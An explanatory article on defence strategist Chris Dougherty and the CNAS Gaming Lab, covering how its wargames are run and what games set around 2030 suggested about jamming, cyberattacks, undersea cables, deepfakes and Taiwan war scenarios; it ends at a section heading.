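# Chris Dougherty and the CNAS Gaming Lab: wargaming AI, autonomy, cyber and space in future war

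## Who is Chris Dougherty, and how does a CNAS wargame work?

Chris Dougherty is an American defence strategist and wargame designer. He helped write the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which made competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's top priority, and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In October 2020 he and Becca Wasser, who had led games at the RAND Corporation, became co-leads of its new Gaming Lab. His own games were mostly set in a war over Taiwan or in the Baltic region around 2030. They focused on the satellites, computer networks and radio links that commanders use to track where things are and send orders, and on how each side would fight, with or without artificial intelligence, once those systems began to fail.

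### What counts as a wargame

A wargame is an exercise in which people playing opposing sides make decisions and then face the consequences. In Dougherty's games, a blue team plays the United States and its allies, and a red team plays China or Russia. Prussian officers played a version on maps in the nineteenth century, and the basic idea has not changed much since. A wargamer at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) describes a wargame as a synthetic environment in which players make decisions, see what other players' decisions lead to, and so work through a simplified version of a difficult problem. The researcher Andrew Reddie told Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that wargames differ from computer models of war because people inside the game make decisions that matter, often against another team doing the same.

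Dougherty defines a wargame more strictly than most. *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* calls a game "real" only if the players had to make decisions and live with the results. That excludes workshops, seminars and the BOGSAT, the trade's acronym for a bunch of guys sitting around a table. He grants that such events have their purposes, but he objects when officials claim to have "wargamed" an issue after a guided discussion with no urgency, no opponent and nothing to fear. At virtually every game he has attended, he writes, some senior player has admitted to never having done this before. He compares such players to a football team that talks through its playbook and never scrimmages.

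A practitioner who delivers games to government sponsors argued in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that it does not matter what an event is called if players or sponsors leave better equipped for their jobs. That is reasonable if the purpose is training, but much less so if someone later cites the event as evidence about a war, because a seminar produces only opinions about whether a plan would work, without giving another team the chance to wreck it as a game does.

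### From the Rangers to CNAS

Dougherty served as an airborne infantryman in the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment from 1997 to 2000, and holds degrees in international studies from the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins. He learned wargaming at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. According to an old staff biography on LittleSis, a database of influential people, he supported games there on "anti-access/area-denial" threats, meaning missiles and other weapons that a country like China could use to keep US forces at a distance. He also contributed to monographs on AirSea Battle, a concept for operating against such threats. He worked in the Pentagon's policy office from 2014 to 2018, according to Defense One's *Chris Dougherty*. According to C4ISRNET's *Chris Dougherty*, a conference biography, he led the writing of major sections of the 2018 strategy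 and developed the wargaming and analysis that fed into it. The project he then ran at CNAS, "A New American Way of War", took up a problem from that strategy: how to make US information and command systems harder to knock out.

The sources cited here do not settle when Dougherty left CNAS or what he did next. He was still a senior fellow in August 2022, according to Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022), and CNAS published his report on military logistics, *Buying Time* (2023), the following April. Wasser was still "co-lead" of the Lab in CNAS's *Wargame offers lessons for Defense Department* (2022). Less than a year later, *Bad Blood* (Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick, 2023), a statement for a House committee, gave her title as "Lead", which suggests that Dougherty's role in the Lab had ended by then. The author note to an older announcement (CNAS,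 2022) now describes him as a former senior fellow, and he was not on the Lab's team page in March 2026. An undated C4ISRNET biography still lists him as co-lead.

### The Gaming Lab

The Lab opened during a revival of wargaming. Dougherty told Army Times that wargames had once dominated defence debates, then sank to a low point in the 2000s while the US military was preoccupied with counterinsurgency. The revival began around 2015, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, and General Paul Selva published a call for more wargames. By 2020 Work was a senior fellow at CNAS, and he endorsed the Lab when it launched on 14 October.

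CNAS (2020) promised three kinds of unclassified games in its launch statement. Operational wargames examine how a future campaign might be fought and where each side holds an advantage. Strategy games add diplomacy, information and economics to the military side, and examine how political and military leaders make decisions. A later example, *When the Chips Are Down*, explored how China might put pressure on Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The third kind, "expert elicitation", is a looser category that includes scenario exercises, simulations and tabletop exercises. Tabletop exercises are guided discussions of a scenario, often with lighter rules and fewer consequences than a wargame.

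These labels are a poor guide to what happened at an event. CNAS lists *Bad Blood*, the game it ran for the House committee, among its operational wargames, but the designers titled it a "TTX", or tabletop exercise. Whether an event meets Dougherty's standard for a real game depends on what the players decided and what happened to them afterwards.

Most of Dougherty's own games were operational, though he was starting to try other kinds. In December 2020 he was preparing a game with Taiwanese participants, and wanted it to include people from foreign ministries and treasuries as well as defence officials. The game appealed to him partly because US officials find it difficult to work directly with Taiwan's government, so the two sides may have quite different ideas of how a crisis would unfold.

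He described that plan in *Like Your Brain Has Just Gone to the Gym* (Dougherty, Wasser and Gilliam, 2020), a podcast for the US Army War College, where he also gave three purposes for the games. The first is analysis, by which he means working out new ways of fighting. The second is education, where he distinguishes between knowing something from a PowerPoint slide and understanding it from having lived through it, even in play. The third is developing new designers and players, and new policymakers who know how to use a game. Wasser was about to start a project called "Game On" for this third purpose. A game can serve one purpose well and another badly, since players may learn a great deal from a scenario whose outcome is no guide to a real war.

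### A game, step by step

A game begins with a research question. In *More than Half the Battle* (Dougherty, 2021), the question was how American, Chinese and Russian ways of using information and commanding forces would interact in a conflict around 2030. The CNAS defence team ran more than ten wargames on this question over 18 months. More than eight were set in the Indo-Pacific and covered campaigns lasting from several days to several weeks.

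The designers then write a scenario. It sets the year, the place, the forces on each side and their positions at the start, and it may also specify which allies take part. CNAS deliberately chose unfamiliar situations. Defence professionals are used to a small set of standard scenarios, and Wasser said that the Lab saw more "fighting the scenario" than usual. Wargamers use that term when players argue that the situation would never arise instead of dealing with it. She put some of this down to unfamiliarity and said that the Lab had found it fairly easy to overcome.

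Outsiders can easily miss how much a wargame's scenario decides in advance. In August 2022, Dougherty played in a game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. It used maps, blue and red blocks, twenty-sided dice and a team of umpires. On the first turn the US side lost an aircraft carrier. "We took a giant face shot," Dougherty said afterwards, and Mark Cancian, who had helped to design the game, replied that this always happens. Army Times noted that the carrier's location was part of the opening position, not the players' choice. The sinking may well reflect a real danger to carriers near Chinese missiles, but a summary saying that the US team "lost a carrier" would obscure the fact that neither Dougherty nor his teammate had decided to put it there.

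The length of the campaign matters in the same way, because the designer's choice of when to stop has a large effect on who seems to be winning. Dougherty remarked after the CSIS game that simulations covering only a few days tend to end with the United States in a dire position, because its losses come early. Over several weeks, Chinese losses mount and American reinforcements arrive.

The next step is choosing the players, which Dougherty considers critical. He likes contrarians who attack the game's assumptions and his own, but he needs people who will eventually accept the game as built and play it. He tries to avoid anyone who will argue over every roll of the dice. Wasser wanted to get beyond the usual players, which meant asking for recommendations, cold-calling offices and writing to people whose names she had seen on good work. She also had to get newcomers to return often enough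 to feel comfortable.

Regular players still mattered. In the acknowledgments to his 2021 paper, Dougherty thanks more than twenty wargaming "regulars", many of them serving officers and many others think-tank analysts. One is Eric Heginbotham of MIT, who a year later helped umpire the CSIS game that Dougherty played in. Experienced players make for better games, but when two think tanks reach similar conclusions about Taiwan, some of the same people may have played a part in both sets of games.

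In each round, every team discusses the situation and commits to a set of moves, which at CNAS the teams recorded on a slide deck. The designers collected the decks and decided what the moves achieved, a step called adjudication. Adjudicators can use fixed rules, dice, expert judgement or some mixture. The Lab had a rule set for its operational games, but Dougherty called it "eminently flexible". If a player objected that the game misrepresented a weapon, the designers would discuss it and usually change the model. This is a sensible way to use the players' expertise, but it means that the rules could change during a game and that a confident player with a good argument could shift what counted as possible.

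Any rule set also has to leave out most of reality, which Dougherty called one of the hardest problems in the field. The rules must be simple enough for players to keep in mind but still represent combat in which events in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum (the frequencies that radio, radar and jammers use) affect one another. He expected AI and autonomous systems to make this even harder.

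After adjudication, the teams see what happened to their forces and plan the next round. Unlike in a seminar, losses carry over, so a blue team that has used up its missiles in the first round has to fight the second without them. In a photograph from one of the Baltic games, red cubes on the map mark the US forces already lost.

When play stops, everyone goes straight into a hot wash, a discussion in which players explain what they did and why. This helps analysts because the moves alone rarely show the players' reasoning. A red team that leaves Japanese bases alone might be afraid of bringing Japan into the war, or might have run short of missiles. Note-takers, who at CNAS were often interns, help to preserve such details. *After the Wargame*, from CNA, a research organisation with its own wargaming team, likewise begins its account of analysis with the hot wash and the notes. Dougherty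 considers the period just after a game the most important for influencing policy because the energy the game creates fades quickly, but this is also when the designers want a rest.

The podcast took its title from a hot wash at the end of one online series, when a veteran wargamer, whom Wasser did not name, told the group, "I feel like my brain has just gone to the gym." She took this as a sign that the Lab was doing something right. The remark is a useful judgment of the game's educational value, particularly from someone so hard to impress, but it doesn't show whether the adjudicators represented the war accurately.

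### Playing online

The pandemic forced the Lab to move its games online, which turned out to be an advantage for Dougherty's subject. He writes that the virtual format let the researchers control each team's information and communications separately. Suppose a scenario calls for jamming that cuts a US air commander off from the ships. Around a table, the person playing the air commander can still hear the naval players and has to pretend not to. Online, the designers can close the channel between these players, and can also tamper with the information that reaches a team. Dougherty told the podcast that the format reflected rather well the difficulties US forces would face against China or Russia, and that he hoped to keep parts of it after the pandemic.

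Playing online made adjudication worse, though. In a shared room, players can watch an umpire consult a rule or roll a die, and can object on the spot. Online, the slides went to the designers and results came back, and Dougherty found it very hard to do this openly. Players would ask what had happened to a move, and sometimes a file-sharing app had failed and the move had never properly arrived. He said the team fixed most of these faults, but not all. In a game about broken communications, players may struggle to tell an accidental failure from a deliberate one. Anyone using the results could also mistake a move the adjudicators never saw for one that failed.

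### Running the battle thousands of times

A single game gives only one outcome, which may be partly down to luck. CSIS dealt with this by playing its Taiwan scenario 22 times under different conditions, such as whether Japan fought from the start or whether the Philippines let US forces use its bases. CNAS worked with Group W, a modelling company. Dougherty stressed that the company's analysts helped develop the game and attended it, rather than waiting for a finished report, so they saw for themselves which problems had mattered to the players. He wanted this to become normal practice. Wargamers and modellers had long worked separately, and some modellers had resisted when Work pushed the Pentagon to take games more seriously as analysis.

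The team used an agent-based, stochastic model for the 2021 paper. "Agent-based" means that the program simulates each participant in a battle individually, with its own rules, and the large-scale result emerges from their encounters. "Stochastic" means that chance affects every run. For example, a blue team in a Baltic game might find and hit a Russian column even though half of its own radio links are down. If the same attempt succeeds in most of several thousand runs, rather than a handful, the players probably found something that works and weren't just lucky.

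Dougherty says these runs can be used to check for flukes and to try alternatives, such as different communications networks or ways of controlling forces, that there was no time to play with people. The work concentrated on one task, finding and targeting enemy ground forces when command and communications were damaged.

This is an improvement on trusting a single game, but it has limits. A simulation is better at exposing lucky dice than strange decisions, because someone has to write the agents' rules beforehand and may not anticipate how a person would panic or misread an order. The closeness that Dougherty values also has a drawback. If the modellers take their assumptions about sensors and jamming from the game, the model will tend to produce similar results even where both are wrong. The simulation in the 2021 paper covered parts of a Russia-Baltic scenario, while most of the games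 were about the Pacific. Dougherty said in the podcast that the Lab used modelling on many of its games, but his Taiwan results do not come with the same published check.

### When players refight the Gulf War

Dougherty said that "probably more than a couple" of his games had not worked, each time because the players had misunderstood what he wanted from them. His project was meant to explore new ways of fighting, but many of his players had spent twenty or thirty years mastering the old one. Given a problem, they would first try to suppress all the enemy's air defences and then launch operations in a neat sequence, much as the United States did against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. This frustrated him because, he said, his team's analysis and earlier games had already shown that this approach did not work.

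"Miscommunication" may be too kind a word for it, or perhaps too narrow. If experienced officers are asked for something new and still choose the Gulf War plan, that is evidence of what US commanders might do in a real crisis, and Dougherty himself called it instructive. But the game largely failed to serve his purpose, because it tested the old approach again instead of the new one.

Dougherty admitted that a designer in that position is tempted to step in and force the players onto the track he hoped they would explore. He described a tension between leaving the game open, so that it stays a reasonably unbiased piece of analysis, and steering the players. He offered no rule for resolving it, and it is hard to see what the rule would be. Some steering is legitimate, because a designer who wants to learn how a new concept performs has to get somebody to try it. But if players choose the old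 approach freely and the designer coaches them through the new one, the coaching might explain a better result for the new one. The belief that the old approach fails also came partly from games whose rules the same team had written.

Dougherty described being restrained by a colleague, Ed McGrady, an adjunct fellow at the Lab who had thirty years of wargaming experience and had already tried most things. When Dougherty arrived with an idea he thought would be great, McGrady would tell him when he had run it before and why it had failed.

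## What did his games set in 2030 suggest about AI, cyber and space?

In the games behind *More than Half the Battle*, American teams usually lost control of their information before losing the battle. Chinese and Russian teams opened by jamming satellite links, breaking into networks and cutting undersea cables. AI played a smaller part than readers might now expect, appearing most vividly in fake videos. Most of what Dougherty wrote about AI in 2021 was advice on what the US should try rather than an account of how players had used it.

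### Heavy losses and a familiar opening

In the Indo-Pacific games, typical losses exceeded the combined American and Japanese ship and aircraft losses in the 1942 battles of the Coral Sea and Midway. Long-range missiles found their targets and caused catastrophic destruction when communications held up. When communications failed, both sides scrambled to work out what was happening and to get orders to their forces. Dougherty gives no loss figures for individual games. The totals must have depended heavily on the designers' rules for how often missiles hit, so the comparison with 1942 conveys the scale of losses in the games but does not forecast those in a real war.

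Most red teams followed what Dougherty calls a "script", a fairly consistent series of opening attacks on US information and command systems. The script quickly gave them an edge in tasks like targeting ships at long range, and worked in nearly every scenario where the US team fought according to current concepts. US teams found workarounds, but generally too few or too late to change the outcome.

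The convergence of so many teams on one script is mainly evidence of how American specialists expect China and Russia to fight. The players were Americans acting as Chinese and Russian planners, and many of them presumably knew the same published doctrine. Dougherty reads neither Mandarin nor Russian and relied on translations and secondary sources.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began much as the games would suggest. About an hour before the ground attack, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, which Ukraine's forces used. The hackers attacked equipment on the ground rather than the satellite itself, as red teams had tended to do. Western governments blamed Russia.

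The rest of the invasion went very differently. Russian commanders sent small units forward without support and failed to destroy Ukraine's air force on the ground. In *Strange Debacle*, Dougherty (2022) conceded that Western analysts had clearly overestimated Russia's forces, and two of his explanations apply to his games. Designers assume that adversaries are competent, and analysts had mostly studied wars between Russia and NATO, such as a limited thrust into the Baltic states. He still defended the assumption of competence, because overestimating an enemy wastes money while underestimating one can lead to catastrophe. That is a sensible rule for defence planning, but it means that the Russian teams' smooth coordination was partly an assumption of the games, so the games can't be used as evidence that Russia's army could fight that way.

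### Jamming satellites without destroying them

Uplink jamming was the most common attack on satellite communications. The attacker broadcasts radio noise from the ground towards a satellite so that it can't pick out its users' signals. When this worked, as it often did, US forces broke up into small groups that could talk only to units within direct radio range. Each group then fought its own battle with whatever weapons it had nearby.

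Russian teams jammed more broadly than Chinese ones. They moved quickly from particular frequencies to large parts of the spectrum because they expected this to hurt US operations more than their own. Neither side's jamming cut off US communications completely. Both blue and red teams used drones and other long-endurance aircraft as makeshift relays when satellite links failed.

Red teams also targeted GPS, which US forces rely on for navigation, timing and guiding weapons. They used cyberattacks against the system as a whole and false signals against individual weapons, sometimes steering a bomb towards a hospital or school so they could publicise the result. Several teams physically attacked ground stations, but no team physically attacked a GPS satellite, and players were generally reluctant to destroy anything in orbit.

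Dougherty thought this restraint fitted the Chinese and Russian interest in keeping a war limited, since debris could damage their own satellites and those of neutral countries. But in an endnote he warned against relying on it, because the games covered only the opening days and weeks of a war and the American players may have been projecting their hopes onto Chinese and Russian planners.

Another endnote gives more reason to doubt this restraint. Only one red team, a Russian one, attacked the systems that the US uses to track objects in space, and it used reversible means. One blue team hacked the Russian equivalent. Space experts pushed for the attack in both cases. Dougherty suggests that other teams held back partly because they feared escalation, since these systems are closely tied to nuclear warning. But some teams may have had nobody who understood the opportunity, and a real Chinese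 headquarters would have plenty of people who did.

The pattern has held so far in Ukraine, where Russian jamming has thrown GPS-guided weapons off target while the GPS satellites remain intact. But the war there is a weak test of what would happen in a war with the United States, because destroying the satellites would have meant attacking a nuclear power that was not fighting.

### Networks, cables and the data centres nobody attacked

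In cyberspace, red teams often began with logistics. They broke into the networks of US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, to get the timetable for deployments. Many logistics networks are unclassified and open to contractors with poor security. The teams also penetrated air operations centres, the headquarters that plan and direct air campaigns, to steal the list of planned sorties. Blue teams expected many of these attacks and planted false data for the intruders to find. Dougherty advised the US military to assume that an enemy is already inside its networks and to practise working on them anyway.

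Undersea cables carry most internet traffic between continents, and red teams attacked them where they come ashore. Taiwan, Japan, Guam and Hawaii often lost their cable connections and had to rely on satellite links, which carry less data and were easier to jam. Russian teams had less success in the Atlantic because they had too few specialised submarines to cut its many cables quickly. Some players hoped to "herd" traffic onto networks they could exploit more easily, but none managed it.

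Dougherty recommended using unmanned systems to guard the cables, and thought they might not need to patrol large areas of ocean because so many of the attacks in the games were near the shore. But ships' anchors have damaged several cables in the Baltic Sea since 2023, out at sea and in peacetime, which gives reason to doubt his view. Investigators have struggled to establish whether the damage was deliberate, and a wartime game is little help with that problem.

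No red team physically attacked a data centre. Dougherty noticed the omission and warned that the Pentagon should expect such attacks, by missiles, special forces or covert means, as it moved more of its work to the cloud. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the attacks knocked out two of the three zones in one of Amazon's cloud regions.

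Dougherty asked what the players had left alone and spotted a target they had missed. He was thinking of attacks meant to disrupt military work, but Iran may have had other aims. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the US or Israel used these sites for military computing. It suggested that Iran may also have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt everyday services such as banking.

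### Ramstein: a move and its countermove

In one Baltic game, the Russian team attacked the air operations centre at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, hoping to disrupt American command of the air war in Europe. The blue team quickly moved the centre's work to Pope, an air base in North Carolina. This perplexed and frustrated the Russian players, who still wanted to disrupt the centre but were wary of the escalation that a strike so deep inside the United States might cause.

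Dougherty concluded that the US should prepare to make such moves, so that an enemy has to choose between leaving a vital system alone and risking a much larger war. Chinese teams faced a similar choice over American bases in Japan. They debated at length whether to strike the bases, because an attack might bring Japan's own forces fully into the war.

The players chose both the attack on Ramstein and the response, but the game's designers had to decide whether an air operations centre could move in time. If the precedent Dougherty cited had been the only evidence, I would trust that decision less than any other part of the episode.

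In that precedent, a one-day exercise in September 2019, staff at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina ran Middle East air operations that the centre at Al Udeid, Qatar, normally handled. Vidal, in *AFCENT executes command and control of AFCENT from Shaw AFB US*, described the exercise as a proof of concept. Dougherty (2021), in *Confronting Chaos*, acknowledged that moving control to Shaw had taken months to plan and that commanders in a crisis would need to be able to do it immediately.

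The 2026 war with Iran was a much better test. Iranian missiles severely damaged the Al Udeid centre in the early weeks, but the building was not in use. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Severely Damaged US Air Ops Center in Qatar*, the US had directed the campaign from Shaw since the first day, and the strikes did not interfere with it. By 2024 Shaw already had about half the staff, with 300 to 400 people at each site.

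This supports Dougherty's advice about preparing to relocate, but the US had spent years building up the second centre, while the blue team moved only after Russia had attacked. It offers little evidence about whether fear of escalation would restrain an enemy, because Iran had no missiles that could reach South Carolina. Russia has such missiles, and it could also try to hack the new centre without firing at American soil.

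### Deepfakes and decoys

One team playing China released deepfake videos, made with AI, that showed Taiwan's president and the chief of its general staff surrendering. It also faked footage of several waves of Chinese troops ashore when only one had landed and was barely holding a narrow beachhead. The team wanted to convince Taiwan that its position was hopeless and to draw its limited reserves to the wrong place.

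Dougherty asks readers to imagine how such videos might confuse the people defending a port at a critical moment. He reports no result showing that they would, and it is hard to see how an adjudicator could have determined one. In March 2022, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms appeared on a hacked Ukrainian news site. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly rebutted it with his own video. The red team had anticipated the tactic, but its first prominent wartime use failed. Taiwan might find a good fake harder to rebut if its cables had been cut, as they often were in the games.

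Older forms of deception had clearer effects. Chinese teams hid their most important landing ships inside rings of warships and commercial vessels, kept the landing ships' radios and radars silent, and scattered decoys through the fleet. They also cluttered the Taiwan Strait with derelict ships. In Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, Russian teams moved their air defences around the city, switched their radars on only in short bursts and set out decoys. Blue teams had to fly more sorties, use more weapons and lose more aircraft to suppress these defences. Blue strikes also killed more Russian civilians, which the Russian teams then used as propaganda. The games did not fully cover the political consequences.

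### Degradation dominance

Dougherty's main conclusion was that the Pentagon should stop trying to regain information dominance, the lopsided advantage it had over Iraq in 1991. He proposed that it pursue "degradation dominance" instead. US forces would fight effectively with damaged systems while damaging the enemy's in proportion, so that China or Russia would lose confidence in a quick, decisive victory. He compared this to night fighting. After Vietnam, where its enemies had used darkness to escape American firepower, the US military invested in night-vision equipment and training until it preferred to fight at night.

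To make the threat credible, he wanted the US to announce that it would respond proportionally to attacks on its information systems. It would reserve the right to strike any system involved, even one that China or Russia had mixed in with nuclear forces. He argued that both countries already expect such attacks and that a clear policy might reduce miscalculation. This seems to me the riskiest of his proposals.

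A government that sees its nuclear command links failing may act before it knows whether the attack was proportional. Games that stop after a few weeks offer little reassurance about what it would do.

The other half of the idea is learning to operate with damaged systems, which Dougherty calls operating "loose". Under the existing "tight" system, a fighter pilot who finds a missile launcher may have to send a request up through the Air Force to a joint headquarters, which passes it down through the Army to a rocket battery. In a loose system, the pilot could assign the target to the battery directly. Senior commanders would set the aim and leave junior ones to decide how to achieve it, so units could keep fighting when they lost contact with headquarters. Radios across the force would translate between one another's formats and pass messages along whatever route still worked.

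Blue teams also improvised looser targeting. They used cheap drones and ground sensors to find the general area where vehicles were, then hit the whole area with weapons such as cluster munitions rather than locating each vehicle precisely. Dougherty recognised that this would need rules to prevent excessive civilian casualties. Commanders kept tighter control over scarce weapons and strikes on Russian or Chinese territory. He expected real forces to need both looser targeting and tighter control.

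### What the simulation tested

The computer simulation tested only part of this. It compared the existing hierarchy with two looser systems in a hunt for mobile Russian forces in eastern Latvia. Both looser systems found more of the enemy, did so more consistently and delivered more of their weapons on target. They offered no significant benefit against fixed targets such as ports and airfields.

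In the published charts, detection rates range only from about 80 to 94 percent, so even the hierarchy found most of the enemy. This is surprising, given that blue teams repeatedly lost contact with their sensors and networks in the games. The model may have included milder disruption than the games did, or covered only a narrow part of the problem. Dougherty thought the broad result would probably apply, with caveats, to Chinese ships and troops around Taiwan. His conclusions about escalation, deepfakes, cables and the Ramstein move are based only on game play and judgement.

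### AI as it looked in 2021

Dougherty also recommended AI and "bounded autonomy", which lets machines act on their own within limits that people have set. Loose operations give junior commanders more to do under fire, and he did not want to give each of them a miniature staff, so much of the work would have to be automated. He called for experiments to find out how this could work, and reported no game or simulation that compared forces with and without it.

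The paper illustrates his idea with a fictional scene in which an American company commander in Latvia has drones that fly themselves and choose the best route for sending data back to her. They send short bursts describing what has moved, which are harder to jam than live video. Her screen adds these changes to a stored 3D map, and she still decides what her soldiers do.

At CNAS's *Virtual Panel Discussion on Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control* (2020), Dougherty had described the division of labour more generally, with machines recognising patterns in large amounts of data and people making rapid decisions. That view was reasonable at the time but now looks narrow. His 2021 paper does not mention language models, which can summarise reports, write code and help draft plans.

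He also wanted to use deception against Chinese and Russian algorithms. Both countries were automating their command systems, partly to make up for weaknesses in their officers, and false data might cause those systems to make bad decisions or commanders to stop trusting them. But American AI would be vulnerable to the same deception. In the games he describes, the decoys that caused trouble were mostly the red teams', and he offers no evidence that US systems would be harder to fool.

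By 2026 the US military was using AI that depended on the kind of infrastructure the red teams had ignored. RUSI notes that Amazon's cloud hosts the Maven Smart System, a US military AI system built by Palantir. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a newsletter article, reports that the military also used that cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's language model Claude. The military did not disclose whether the March strikes had affected its operations. In *Confronting Chaos*, Dougherty had proposed that forward units keep data in local cloud storage so that they could work without distant servers. An AI assistant for those units would also need to work without distant servers, or it would fail when the long-range links did.

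## What happened in the games played for the public and for officials?

Between 2020 and 2023, CNAS also ran games for members of the public, Taiwanese experts, television viewers and members of Congress. These games were shorter and simpler than those behind *More than Half the Battle*. Players still attacked satellites and networks in some of them, but AI hardly features in the published accounts.

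### Four hundred people and one island

The first, "A Deadly Game", took place online on 22 July 2020, almost three months before the Gaming Lab opened. In the scenario, set in 2030, China puts troops and civilians on one of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China threatens to use force against anyone who enters the surrounding sea or airspace. Japan sends amphibious troops to take the island back. US ships and aircraft go with them, under orders to support Japan while trying to avoid combat with Chinese forces.

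The plan soon failed. Peck (2020), in *Slaughter in the East China Sea*, reported that the US could not step in without American and Chinese forces firing on each other. A columnist for The Japan Times (2020), one of more than 400 participants, wrote that the teams attacked each other's command and information systems and that the red team kept the island. He learned a lot from the event but felt ambivalent about what happened.

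The game was part of Dougherty's project. CNAS's *A Deadly Game* (2020) describes it as a way to explore command and information concepts for "a New American Way of War", but does not specify what he did on the day. The game seems to have worked as public education, but it is weak evidence about a war because the scenario had settled so much in advance. One force had orders to help retake an occupied island without fighting its occupiers, which put it in trouble before anyone made a move.

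### The poison frog

In their Army War College podcast, Dougherty and colleagues had looked ahead to a US–Taiwanese game in January 2021. It was almost certainly the one that Dougherty, Matuschak and Hunter (2021) described that October in *The Poison Frog Strategy*. They thanked Taiwan's representative office in Washington for contributing to the game. Each team had to take diplomatic, military, information and economic action on every move, the mixture Dougherty had wanted. They did not say when the game was played, but a CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2022) places it in 2021. *The Poison Frog Strategy* describes the players only as defence, policy and subject experts, so it is unclear whether they included the diplomats and treasury officials Dougherty had wanted.

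The scenario was set in 2025. Chinese forces use an exercise as cover to seize Dongsha, a small atoll in the South China Sea that Taiwan controls. They take its garrison of 500 marines to the mainland, and China begins turning the island into a base. Three online teams played three moves over two three-hour sessions. One team represented the United States, another represented Taiwan, and the third combined the China experts with the adjudicators and the players for other countries.

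The American and Taiwanese teams got in each other's way from the start. Taiwan's team wanted to begin with diplomacy, while the Americans immediately planned to retake the island and sent Marines and an Army task force to Taiwan. The Americans saw these troops as something to trade for a Chinese withdrawal. The Chinese team took advantage of this by refusing to negotiate with Taiwan until the troops left. If they left, China could declare victory, and if they stayed, the US would have to sustain an exposed force close to China. Meanwhile, Taiwan's team had opened a back channel to the Chinese team without telling the Americans, who were still considering further escalation.

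Dougherty and colleagues attributed the early confusion to technical problems, a language barrier and different assumptions about the crisis. We can learn little about how governments would behave from a bad video connection. The different assumptions are more worrying, and Dougherty had hoped a joint game would expose such differences.

The crisis included space and cyber only in outline. When the Chinese team targeted American satellites, the US team targeted Chinese ones in return. Dougherty and his co-authors criticised this habit of matching each move because it left the initiative with China. The US and Taiwanese teams later limited their offensive military action to reversible measures such as cyberattacks and electronic warfare. AI and drones do not appear in the paper.

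Neither team found a good way to get the island back. Sanctions were too slow, and force risked a war that both wanted to avoid. The paper therefore recommends turning such islands into what the players called "poison frogs", which are small but painful to swallow. Taiwan would station garrisons there that could force China to fight, and prepare to destroy any infrastructure China might use. The US and Taiwan would also agree on penalties in advance and publicise them.

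The game did not test this advice, though it is plausible. Play began after China had taken Dongsha, so no Chinese team had to decide whether to attack a well-defended island. The designers also deliberately left any escalation to the US and Taiwan. Because the adjudicators were on the same team as the China experts, it is hard to separate the opponent's choices from what the adjudicators allowed.

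### A war over Taiwan, on television

The Lab's best-known game was "Dangerous Straits", which NBC's Meet the Press filmed in April 2022 and broadcast that May. Dougherty played on the blue team with Michèle Flournoy, who chaired the CNAS board; Mike Holmes, a retired Air Force general; and two members of Congress, Mike Gallagher and Mikie Sherrill (CNAS, 2022). Joel Wuthnow of National Defense University led the red team, which included Becca Wasser and the CNAS chief executive, Richard Fontaine. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directed the CNAS defence programme, led the adjudicators.

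Pettyjohn, Wasser and Dougherty, who had taken part as an umpire, a red player and a blue player, then wrote the report. They knew each team's reasoning first-hand, but they were also analysing their own decisions.

In the scenario, China invaded Taiwan in 2027 after a new government in Taipei moved towards permanent independence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In CNAS-Led Taiwan Wargame, No Air Superiority, No Quick Win* gives a detailed account of the three rounds, which covered perhaps several weeks of fighting. The red team opened by seizing Taiwan's outer islands and striking American bases in Japan, Guam and the Marianas. It later hit Australian air bases and fuel depots that US forces were using, and then bases in Hawaii and Alaska.

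The blue team had scattered its aircraft around the region to make them harder to hit. It attacked Chinese ports and ships but avoided targets deep inside China. Neither side won control of the air, and both used up most of their best missiles in the early rounds. Chinese troops got ashore, though more slowly than planned.

The frustrated red team then set off a nuclear "test" over the eastern Pacific to show that it could reach the United States. The blue team carried on, and Pettyjohn said afterwards that its players seemed to think China was bluffing and were willing to call the bluff. When play stopped, China held Taipei and much of northern Taiwan but had lost an enormous number of ships and aircraft. A ground war was about to begin, and the blue team was preparing to bring more forces in close.

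In CNAS's *Dangerous Straits* (2022), Pettyjohn, Wasser and Dougherty concluded that neither side was likely to win quickly. They wanted the Pentagon to buy more long-range missiles and undersea weapons, gain access to more bases, plan with Japan and Australia, and prepare for a long war and the risk of escalation. They also urged Congress to fund improvements in the Pacific, and urged Taiwan to stockpile weapons and train its reserves.

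The executive summary of "Dangerous Straits" does not mention AI, cyberattacks or satellites. Holmes said the blue team talked a lot about China's ability to command its forces and about protecting the blue team's own ability to command, but did not examine particular systems. The weapons were those already in the Pentagon's five-year spending plans, and the players made high-level decisions. "Dangerous Straits" therefore can't show whether Dougherty's ideas about fighting with damaged networks would work, even though he was on the team that might have tried them.

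The nuclear result attracted the most attention. *A Fight Over Taiwan Could Go Nuclear* (Foreign Affairs, 2022) presents the game as a demonstration that a real war "could very well go nuclear". A single game can't demonstrate that, but this one did show that one team of Americans, two of them senior figures at CNAS, considered a nuclear warning a reasonable move for China.

The Lab returned to the question in two later exercises (CNAS, 2023). Both red teams made nuclear threats at the start of the war, but neither felt the need to use a nuclear weapon early on. One eventually used a low-yield weapon against Guam after blue attacks on the Chinese mainland. These results make the 2022 test look less like an outlier, though these were also CNAS exercises.

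### Would China really attack first?

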